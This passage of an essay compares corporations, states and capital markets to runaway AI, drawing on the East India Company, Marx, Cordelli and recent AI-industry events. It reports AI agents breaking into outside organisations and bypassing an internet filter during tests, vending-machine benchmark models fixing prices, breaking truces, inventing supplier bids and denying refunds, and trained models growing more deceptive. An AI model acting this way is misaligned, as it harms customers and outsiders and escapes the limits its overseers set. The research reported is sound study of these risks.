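Parliament's methods relied on what the company and its owners needed. The company needed loans and had to renew its charter every twenty years. Its shareholders mostly lived in Britain and wanted an income, so Parliament could guarantee them one in return for giving up trade. The paperclip machine could not be bought off this way, because it would accept a payment only if it expected that to lead to more paperclips.

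Most of the people the company ruled had no say in any of this. The rebellion of 1857 finally led Parliament to end the company's government and hand India to the British Crown, but millions died in another famine between 1876 and 1878. Parliament had shown that it could shut down a very powerful company, but doing so had not made the government of India serve Indians.

### States and churches

The Crown's record suggests an objection to the slow AI argument. States and churches also outlive their members, pursue goals and resist correction, so these traits don't distinguish corporations from other institutions. The medieval Catholic Church, for example, had no shareholders but collected tithes across Europe for centuries.

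The political theorist David Runciman (2023) makes states central to the comparison in *The Handover*. According to Blake Smith's review in *Literary Review*, Runciman thinks that two artificial intelligences, the state and the corporation, have defined the past few centuries. Thomas Hobbes had already described the state as an artificial being in the seventeenth century. According to a *New Yorker* review extracted in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, Runciman compares the state to a general AI because it serves many functions. He considers a corporation more like a narrow AI, to which the state has given limited freedom for particular purposes.

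Runciman sees both benefits and dangers in states and corporations. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Handing Over Control with David Runciman*, the announcement for a talk, says they have made people richer, safer and healthier but may yet destroy us. Smith writes that Runciman also regards them as the best means of restraining AI. The East India Company gives this some support, since it took a state to shut the company down.

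Donohoe (2023), who was a government minister when he reviewed the book for *The Irish Times*, objects that states and corporations have no life of their own because they don't exist independently of voters or shareholders. Runciman could reply that people don't necessarily control what depends on them. English depends on its speakers, for example, but no speaker can abolish its irregular verbs. Still, this dependence on people is a real difference from AI. A state would stop functioning if every official stopped turning up for work, whereas software can keep running on an unattended server as long as it has power.

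A reviewer for the New Statesman (2023) complained instead that Runciman's detached tone can seem like political quietism. The worry applies to other broad comparisons of this kind. If every large organisation counts as a runaway machine, it is easy to forget that some serve people much better than others and that voters or reformers made the difference.

The comparison is less useful to critics of capitalism once it includes states. They can still argue that profit and competition create problems of their own, but that argument relies on evidence about markets, and the comparison with AI adds little to it.

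### Two opposite lessons

Some people are hopeful that humans can tame AI because they tamed corporations. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* says corporations are sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good, and it expects the rise of intelligent machines to look very different from the nightmare in films. The AI researcher Katja Grace uses the record of corporations more cautiously. She argues, as *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* reports, that the basic case for AI risk seems to imply that human organisations also pose a substantial risk, so their record is a reason to doubt the case.

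*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that the comparison should use the most powerful organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and the largest risks from AI should likewise come from the most powerful systems. The record of governments is less comforting than that of corporations, since governments have built enough nuclear weapons to kill a large share of humanity and have come close to using them.

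The hopeful lesson also assumes that whatever restrained firms would restrain AI. Much of that restraint came from rivals of similar ability, staff whom the law could punish, and time to respond after something had gone wrong. Parliament could pass the Regulating Act after the Bengal famine because the East India Company, despite the harm it had done, could not overthrow Parliament. If an AI moved faster than its overseers, they might not get a second chance to restrain it.

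The pessimistic lesson is that people never managed to control firms, so they won't control AI. This assumes that firms are easier to control, which is plausible in that they act more slowly and depend on human staff. But AI developers can do some things that regulators of companies can't. They can run the same model through thousands of tests and, as *Superintelligence 5* notes of digital minds in general, edit it easily without destroying it. No regulator could have copied DuPont's managers in 1984 and tried different incentives on the copies. These advantages depend on the tests showing how the model will behave outside them, and on the model not resisting the changes.

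The pessimistic lesson also overstates how badly regulation has gone. Stross himself credits regulation with seat belts, and the East India Company no longer exists. Whether this shows that firms can be controlled depends on how much control is needed. Partial success is worthwhile for a legislature that wants fewer road deaths, but it might not be enough against a system that could kill everyone.

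Yudkowsky objects to inferring that AI is harmless because the world has survived corporations, since this treats a precedent as proof of safety. He also objects to calling corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. But he thinks corporations are less dangerous mostly because they are made of people, and those reasons apply less to a corporation that replaces its people with AI.

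## What do AI companies and AI-run businesses show?

AI models have been running small shops since 2025, so there is now some evidence about businesses that have replaced their people with AI. There is more evidence about the companies that build the models, the kind of firm Chiang had in mind. The strongest version of his argument implies that an AI company will never give up much profit to protect other people. A weaker version implies that some will, but only until a rival threatens to overtake them.

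### Promises made in advance

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a subsidiary that could pay investors, capping the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. In December 2024 it proposed to turn this subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It wanted to raise far more money, and the Japanese investor SoftBank said it would put in less if the restructuring failed. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was already suing to hold the company to its original purpose, and twelve former employees filed a brief on his side. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, could also have gone to court. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

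OpenAI's restructuring, completed that October, removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. Competition for capital, Leggett's third mechanism, explains the end of the cap fairly well, and pressure from two state governments helps explain why the nonprofit kept control.

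Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, promised in its 2023 safety policy to stop developing more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, observes that the leading AI companies overtake each other every month or two and none has a lasting lead. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have the lead that its policy now requires before a pause.

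This is the clearest evidence for the weaker version, because a company with a reputation for caution gave up a costly promise and tied the change to competition. A defender can reply that if the most careful company stops, less careful ones will build the same systems. That may be true, but a clothing company could give the same reason for not paying for a filter at a dye works that its rivals also use. A conscientious company and a greedy one would both reach the same decision by this reasoning, so the decision can't show which kind of company made it.

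### Pauses after accidents

Six months later both companies did pause some of their work, after their models attacked outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, covers accidental attacks by both companies' models in his newsletter for that month. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

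OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that an agent in training had bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

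By pausing, the companies risked losing their lead, since a few weeks can be enough in an industry that moves as fast as Evans describes. But a company that cared only about profit might have paused too. Breaking into a company's computers is a crime, and Hugging Face took only days to announce that it had been broken into, whereas DuPont's neighbours took decades to learn what was in their water. Business customers are also unlikely to trust an agent that exceeds its instructions. Anthropic did better than DuPont, which stayed silent, by reporting its own models' break-ins at the end of July, but by then Hugging Face had already made the other attack public.

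Fear of lawsuits is hard to separate from fear of government. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, September 2026) connects the September pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating AI companies for weeks. There is less evidence that staff forced the pauses. Recently departed employees appeared at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk on 5 October (KSAT, October 2026), but only after both companies had acted.

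The shelved release is the hardest of these events to explain with the weaker version, because OpenAI held back a product while its rivals went on selling theirs. It may have been able to do so because it had begun releasing another model less than four weeks earlier. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes that model as the most intelligent and aligned in the world.

### Asking rivals to slow down too

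Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the first proposal. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed about the pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Zuckerberg, whom Chiang had found relaxed about AI in 2017, implied that companies did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

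Amodei, a chief executive, has now stepped back and asked in public whether what his company is doing is a good idea, so Chiang's claim that corporations never do this is too strong. But Amodei's essay fits well with Chiang's other complaint, that the market doesn't reward people for acting on such insight. Anthropic was willing to admit an evaluator alone, which requires little sacrifice from a company. Slowing down could make Anthropic lose its place among the leaders, and Amodei asks for that only if rivals slow down too.

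Such an agreement would need help from government. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a company that kept to the agreement would want assurance that the others did too. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

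### A shopkeeper who was too nice

In all of these cases, people made the decisions. But in 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models by having them run businesses, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The model, which staff called Claudius, stocked a fridge, set prices and dealt with customers by message, and the shop lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

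In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better software and added another AI as its chief executive. Weeks with a loss became rare. The chief executive was supposed to impose discipline, and discounts fell by about 80 percent. But it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic gives more of the credit to procedures, such as making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

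Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. That is nearly the opposite of the fault Stross and Chiang describe. But the models were also careless about the law, and the shop still relied on people to notice when something was wrong. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Both AIs were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it.

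By June 2026 the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafés, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports.

### Cartels among vending machines

Models have behaved much more ruthlessly in simulation. In Andon Labs' test Vending-Bench 2, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The model starts with $500 and is told to do whatever it takes to have as much money as possible at the end. The headline score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In an "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can send each other emails and money.

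In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 from running a vending machine business, according to Futurism, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500. Claude avoided paying refunds, as TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports, and in the Arena it organised a cartel to fix prices.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, went further in July. Reece (2026) quotes an account of a run in which three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If 300 customers care only about price and all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and earns $65. If one charges a cent less, it sells all 300 and earns $192. Every member of a cartel faces this temptation, which is one reason competition protects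 customers. Sol's dishonesty with its partners benefited its customers, but only by a cent a bottle until someone cut the price again.

Another model in that test, Claude Opus 5, broke 11 truces with its rivals, while the other two models broke 2 and 1, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechFeed reports that it set a record of about $11,182 when running a vending machine alone, but came second to Sol in the Arena, with about $7,000 to Sol's $7,400.

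If cheating reliably made money, competition would favour models that cheat. Results from Vending-Bench are mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier versions and earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. But its successor, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse and still finished behind both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Fable 5 was the only model in those runs to propose fixing prices, and GPT-5.5 never accepted such an offer. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, but if the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

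The simulation also differs from a real market in ways that encourage bad behavior. A simulated customer who doesn't get a refund can't sue, and the models often know that no customer exists. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. But it also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later in the same run it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Fable 5 broke a rule it knew, as o3 did in METR's tests.

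Few owners would also put in writing an order to do whatever it takes, so these tests show what some models will do for an employer who wants profit and doesn't ask how they make it. The lunchroom shop can't show whether these models would treat real people the same way, because it used older models with different instructions.

### Training on what sells

Competition can change a model even if nobody tells it to be ruthless. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a Stanford study, trained two small language models that anyone can download, Qwen and Llama, on whatever an audience preferred. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. Another language model then played twenty people with different personalities, who said what they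 thought of the messages and chose one.

El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In one method they used only the winning messages and the reasoning behind them. In the other, they also trained the model to predict what the audience had thought. Afterwards a third AI, GPT-4o, compared new messages with the facts the model had received and counted those that misrepresented them. The second method had these effects:

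| Job and model | How often the trained model beat the original | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

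Falsehoods increased in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had instructed the models to be truthful. In one example, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The abstract makes the effect look larger than this. It reports a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the 14 percent rise is from a low base and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures come from different training methods, and the one that produced the 6.3 percent sales gain increased misleading pitches by 5.7 percent.

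It's also unclear whether lying won over the audience. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more persuasive. When El and Zou showed 925 pairs of Llama's pitches to real people, they chose the trained model's version 56.2 percent of the time. Training did make Llama's pitches more persuasive, then, but the test didn't measure whether false claims were responsible. Training may just have made the models' language more enthusiastic, with a few false details as a by-product.

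Still, the experiment has the same structure as Alchian's account of firms, in which selection can produce profit-seeking behavior that nobody planned. A company that trained its sales model this way could make it slightly more dishonest without anyone there deciding to lie.

### Objections inside an AI organisation

Some AI systems divide up work as human companies do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mostly from Anthropic, compared single models with teams made of copies of the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for business advice. Each of these was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, such as a bank that had increased its profits through discriminatory lending. The copies in a team acted as managers, specialists and interns who emailed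 one another, while the single model had to imagine such a discussion and write the proposal itself.

Other AI models graded the proposals twice, once with a rubric from business-school competitions and once against principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single models on business but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single models refused the task more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed all refusals. Human raters who judged 74 proposals also found the teams' advice less ethical.

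The emails suggest why. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, usually did it without asking what the whole plan was for. Agents with a wider view raised ethical concerns, but their colleagues ignored these and then stopped including those agents in emails. In one of the two software tasks, an agent wrote a news recommender that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having built a more balanced version itself. At DuPont in 1984, the medical and legal departments likewise failed to stop the use of C8, so it appears that an organisation can sideline objectors, whether people or software, without dismissing them.

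A newer model reduced the problem, though not everywhere. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5:

| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Recommending news | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, the newer model improved teams and single agents by the same amount, so the teams stayed just as far behind. Shen and colleagues did not find a consistent gap for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. The study still shows that testing each agent separately is not enough to predict what a group of them will do. But it included no human consultancies, so it can't show that an AI-run firm would give worse advice than McKinsey.

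### An economy with no people in it

Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* follows this process to its end. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company's inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football. The company then replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, each time because doing so is profitable, and an automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the company makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing although none of it serves anybody.

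Alexander himself objects that people founded the first companies, so every company should exist to sell something to people, or to a company that does. Every chain of investment also ends with human owners. A machine with its own preferences would influence the economy only in proportion to the money it held, as the worker and the owner did in the bread-and-computing example. He can imagine people dropping out of the economy only by accident. Two companies might trade steel and mining robots with each other forever, or a long chain of suppliers might drift away from what the final customer wants. If each of a hundred suppliers passed on 99 percent of what the one before it wanted, and the errors never cancelled out, only 37 percent would reach the end.

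Alexander doesn't expect this future, because he thinks a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before a whole economy could form around it. He has a more practical worry about regulation. Companies already look for loopholes when the law forbids something profitable. A company run by a very capable AI would look harder, and it would have only the qualms someone had programmed into it. Regulating companies would then become the same problem as aligning AI.

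### A-corps

The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think the law could use this likeness to control AI. Their paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. An AI could act for it only with a digital certificate, so the authorities could trace every contract or payment to an A-corp and its human owners.

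The proposal is meant to give courts a way to deter AI agents. A government can imprison a human executive, but an AI agent can copy itself, merge with others or disappear, and it is often unclear which agent did what. Arbel and colleagues reason that almost any goal requires money and computing power, so AIs that hold these through an A-corp will want to protect them by sharing control only with AIs that have the same goals. They expect A-corps that fail to do this to waste their resources and go out of business. The survivors would behave like single agents with stable goals, and a court could deter them by threatening to take what they own.

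Like the penalties DuPont faced, this threat deters only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. Selection could also make things worse, because A-corps would over time become more single-minded than human companies, and people might not share their goals.

Arbel and colleagues also answer the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by accumulating a large share of the economy. They argue that if AI does much of the work, then without A-corps the income may well go to the few companies that own the technology. A government could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs or to everyone. Such taxes might do less economic harm than taxes on people, because an AI may not work less when it earns less. Arbel and colleagues rely on politics to deal with other kinds of disempowerment, since people could still vote to ban AI from critical sectors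 or limit the size of A-corps.

This is a reasonable answer to someone who worries only about inequality. It replaces implicit alignment with explicit alignment, so people would receive an income because they had voted for it rather than because anyone needed their work. But Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken both kinds of alignment at once. A government that drew most of its revenue from A-corps would depend less on its citizens and might have less reason to do what they voted for.

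## Is capital out of everyone's control, or under some people's control?

An A-corp would have human owners, but owners control little if competition leaves them only one viable choice. Some people who say that capital has escaped human control mean that nobody controls it, while others mean that a few people control it and everyone else has to live with the results. Replacing the owners would change little if nobody is in control, but could change a lot if the owners are.

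### Marx and the two mills

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx writes that value becomes an "automatic subject". As money becomes goods and then more money (M–C–M′), value seems to grow by itself. Marx thought competition leaves capitalists so little choice that their characters hardly matter, though he didn't think money has a mind.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026), Marx held that capitalists who want to stay in business have to pay the lowest wage the labour market allows and keep finding ways to get more out of each worker. In a passage quoted by In Defence of Marxism, he says that capital ignores workers' health unless society forces it not to, and that this doesn't depend on the good or bad will of any individual capitalist.

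Suppose two cotton mills can each run for ten or twelve hours a day, and each spins one bale an hour. The more yarn they sell, the lower the price. Their profit is £20 a bale if they make 20 bales between them, £18 if they make 22, and £16 if they make 24. Their daily profits are then:

| | Mill B runs 10 hours | Mill B runs 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mill A runs 10 hours | A £200, B £200 | A £180, B £216 |
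| Mill A runs 12 hours | A £216, B £180 | A £192, B £192 |

If B runs ten hours, A earns £216 by running twelve and only £200 by running ten. If B runs twelve, A earns £192 by running twelve and only £180 by running ten. B's owner faces the same choice, so both mills run twelve hours and earn £192 each, although both owners would prefer that both mills run ten and earn £200 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

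The workers lose two hours a day, but customers get more yarn at a lower price. So an outcome that both firms reject can be good for other people, as it was when GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own cartel in the vending-machine test.

The table also doesn't show that either owner has to run twelve hours. Suppose A's owner hates to see exhausted children and would give up £30 a day to avoid it. If B runs twelve hours, she would earn £192 by doing the same and £180 by keeping shorter hours, so she accepts the £12 loss. But if she owes the bank £185 a day, keeping shorter hours will bankrupt her. Competition gives her a reason to run long hours, but it forces her to only if she would lose the mill on the lower profit. Marx's claim about coercion therefore depends, like Alchian's argument about selection, on how close firms are to failing.

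### Domination by nobody in particular

Later Marxists call this kind of pressure impersonal domination, because people are subject to a process rather than to a particular person's orders. Marx's example is the power loom, which roughly halved the labour needed to weave a piece of cloth. Hand-loom weavers still took as long as before, but in Marx's terms an hour of their work now counted for only half an hour. Nobody had ordered them to work faster, but they would earn less if they didn't.

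In *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), Postone, whom Frase quoted when discussing Stross's aliens, compares the result to a treadmill. The first weaver with a power loom has an advantage, but once every weaver has one, the faster pace becomes normal and they start looking for the next improvement. Owners are on the treadmill too, although they live much better than their workers.

Søren Mau's *Mute Compulsion* (2023) takes its title from Marx's phrase for the pressure that economic relations put on people. Mau distinguishes this pressure from both violence and ideology. A worker with no land or savings will go to work because she has to buy food, even if nobody forces her to go or persuades her that work is good. Mau thinks that workers depend on employers and that both depend on the market, so in his theory capitalism can be both class rule and a process nobody runs.

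Alexander makes a similar argument without Marxism in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. One farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm uses one, each earns $700. But whatever the others do, a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so one by one they all switch off their filters and end up earning nothing.

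Two mill owners might escape their dilemma by watching each other and retaliating the next day, but a thousand fish farmers would find that much harder. Alexander thinks the farmers need someone who can enforce a rule.

Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races between countries and in scientific research, where people who use careful methods may lose out to people who publish more. If he is right, the problem is competition that nobody can coordinate, and private property is only one source of it. A world of socialist states could still have an arms race. A Marxist can reply that competition for profit is unusually relentless and affects almost everyone's daily life, but that concerns how severe the problem is under capitalism and doesn't imply that abolishing private ownership would solve it.

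### Cordelli's rule of none

The political theorist Chiara Cordelli agrees that nobody controls capital but doesn't think this amounts to domination. In *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?*, Cordelli (2025) argues that owning a factory doesn't by itself give anyone power over workers, because the factory can run only as long as investors expect it to make a profit. She is responding to philosophers who say that owners, even kind ones, dominate workers much as a slaveholder dominates slaves.

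In the early 1980s, for example, the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. Investors held on to their money instead of putting it into manufacturing, many factories in the Rust Belt closed, and two million jobs disappeared. The machines worked as well as before, and people were still willing to operate them, but investors' expectations had changed, and no factory owner controlled those. Conversely, in 2019 investors valued the ride-hailing company Lyft at $15 billion, although it was making large losses and didn't own its cars.

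In her 2026 lecture *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, Cordelli argues that investors don't rule together as a class, because they compete with one another and have no procedure for making joint decisions. Their interests also conflict. A strict climate law, for example, might hurt investors in oil and enrich investors in wind farms. Many workers have pensions in the same funds as the rich, so it isn't clear who belongs to the class.

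But Cordelli doesn't accept Postone's and Mau's conclusion either. She argues that domination requires either someone's arbitrary will or a difference in status, and that a market involves neither, since it has no will and everyone is subject to it. She adds that if nobody is responsible for the market's effects, it is hard to explain why they are unjust and not merely bad, like hurricane damage.

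Cordelli thinks the real wrong is alienation, meaning that citizens can't see their society as something they have made together or affirm it as their own. She imagines a reliable, transparent computer that decides whether you have children and which career you follow, always in ways you could reasonably endorse. You would still have reason to object, because you took no part in the decisions and couldn't regard the resulting life as yours. She thinks investment markets do something similar to a whole society when they determine which industries grow and which towns lose their jobs. She proposes that citizens plan investment democratically, through public banks and a central agency that sets broad priorities.

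Cordelli's Rust Belt example is awkward for the claim that nobody rules. Federal Reserve officials did not choose which factories would close, but they deliberately raised interest rates, knowing that this would slow the economy. Cordelli accepts that some people have much more influence over investment than others, but answers that even the most powerful investors rely on the cooperation of people they don't control. But a dictator also needs soldiers and tax collectors to obey him, and we still say that he rules.

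A reply in the same journal makes a related point, that an employer could dominate workers without controlling the expectations that keep the business going. Similarly, someone who owns all the wells in a dry town can make thirsty people work for her, although she doesn't control their thirst. A gangster may be powerful only because everyone believes he is, and he can use that power whether or not he created the belief.

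The reply agrees with Cordelli that a market can't dominate anyone, but it suggests that a group can do wrong even if none of its members does. In its example, two sunbathers could save a drowning child only by swimming out together, but each reasonably but wrongly believes that the other won't help. Neither has a duty to swim out alone, since that would achieve nothing, yet together they have a duty to save the child. Capitalists as a group might likewise wrong workers, even though each would go out of business by acting alone. This argument works only if capitalists can act together, so evidence that they do matters more to it than what any one of them intends.

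Much of this dispute is about what to call the problem. Both sides accept that no single investor controls investment and that workers have few alternatives to working for others. But the choice of name affects the remedy. According to the reply, a state might gain control of investment but leave private employers in charge of the workplace, which could end much of the alienation Cordelli describes without ending the domination of workers.

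### People who make the decisions

Other critics think a few people control capital effectively and that talk of runaway systems excuses them. The sociologist C. Wright Mills made this argument in *The Power Elite* (1956). He accepted that history can look like fate when it results from countless small decisions. But he thought power in the United States had become so concentrated in large corporations, the military and the federal government that identifiable people were now making the decisive choices. He argued that calling the results fate let those people avoid responsibility.

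The economic historian Karl Polanyi similarly held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that elites had to plan the free market of the nineteenth century and use the state to create it, and that they then hid their work by claiming that markets arise spontaneously. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* defends the old socialist claim that capitalists dominate workers. It responds to the objection that this claim no longer applies in rich countries, where many workers have safety nets and several possible employers.

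Evidence on share ownership gives these critics some support. In *Hidden Power of the Big Three?* (2017), Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo found that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, were together the largest shareholder in 88 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms. Cordelli replies that asset managers invest other people's money, often buy whatever is in an index that another company compiles, and depend on asset prices they can't set. This is a good answer about which shares they buy but a weaker one about how they vote, because an index doesn't determine whether a fund manager votes to re-elect a company's directors.

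Founders with special shares have more direct control. Suppose a founder owns 14 percent of a company's shares, and each of those shares carries ten votes while everyone else's carry one. For every 100 shares, the founder has 140 votes and the other shareholders have 86, so the founder controls 62 percent of the votes. Zuckerberg's position at Meta is close to this.

In 2022 Meta's share price fell by almost two thirds, and its virtual-reality division lost $13.7 billion. Some investors publicly asked Zuckerberg to spend less on it. He laid off 11,000 people across the company, but the division's losses grew to $16.1 billion in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024, according to Meta's accounts. Shareholders at most companies could have threatened to replace the chief executive, but Zuckerberg's voting control meant that Meta's could only sell their shares. He could keep spending despite their objections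 because advertising earned far more than virtual reality lost, so his freedom came from Meta's market position as well as his votes. The layoffs suggest that he wasn't entirely indifferent to the share price.

### Welcoming the machine

A few writers agree that nobody controls capital and are glad of it. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), the British philosopher Nick Land describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. Land sides with the invader, whereas Stross later used an alien invasion to explain why people feel powerless.

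Land also rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He argues that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one that uses its abilities for any other goal, so only self-improvement survives as a goal in the long run. Even if he is right, that is no reason to welcome the result. People still look for a cure when a disease overcomes its host's defences. Alexander describes competition much as Land does, but he hopes that people will build a superintelligence that shares their values, because he thinks nothing weaker could stop competition from destroying what they care about.

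The online movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 and turned some of Land's ideas into a case for building technology as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon co-founded it under the name "Beff Jezos". The movement's early statement of principles says that nobody can stop the acceleration and that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence and life.

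In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine." Unlike Land, he says that the machine works for people, because innovation makes goods cheaper and lets everyone afford more. He is claiming that markets and technology are aligned with people, which needs evidence about who can afford what.

Campaigning to keep the machine running is also in tension with saying that nobody can stop it. In 2025 Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. If legislators could do nothing to slow the machine, the money would be wasted. The spending suggests that the fund's backers think politicians have some control over the machine and want to influence how they use it.

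### Telling structure from choice

One way to test the two views is to check whether wages change when a company replaces the person in charge. If competition dictates wages, they should change little. Acemoglu, He and le Maire tested this in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022). Within five years of appointing a chief executive with a business degree, American companies paid wages 6 percent lower than they otherwise would have, and Danish companies paid 3 percent less. Sales, investment and employment did not grow faster. When exports rose, managers without business degrees shared some of the gain with workers, while those with business degrees did not.

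This is hard to reconcile with the claim that capitalists have no choice but to pay the minimum, since many of these companies had been paying more and surviving. But the study doesn't show that managers can pay whatever they like, and with a difference of only 3 or 6 percent, other factors must explain most of the wage. Business schools may also be part of the structure, if they teach thousands of managers the same ideas about what they owe shareholders.

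Another test is whether companies support a law that would bind their rivals too. Both owners in the two-mill example should welcome a ten-hour limit, since it would raise their profits from £192 to £200. If owners fight such a law, they probably weren't trapped in that dilemma and were gaining from the long hours at their workers' expense.

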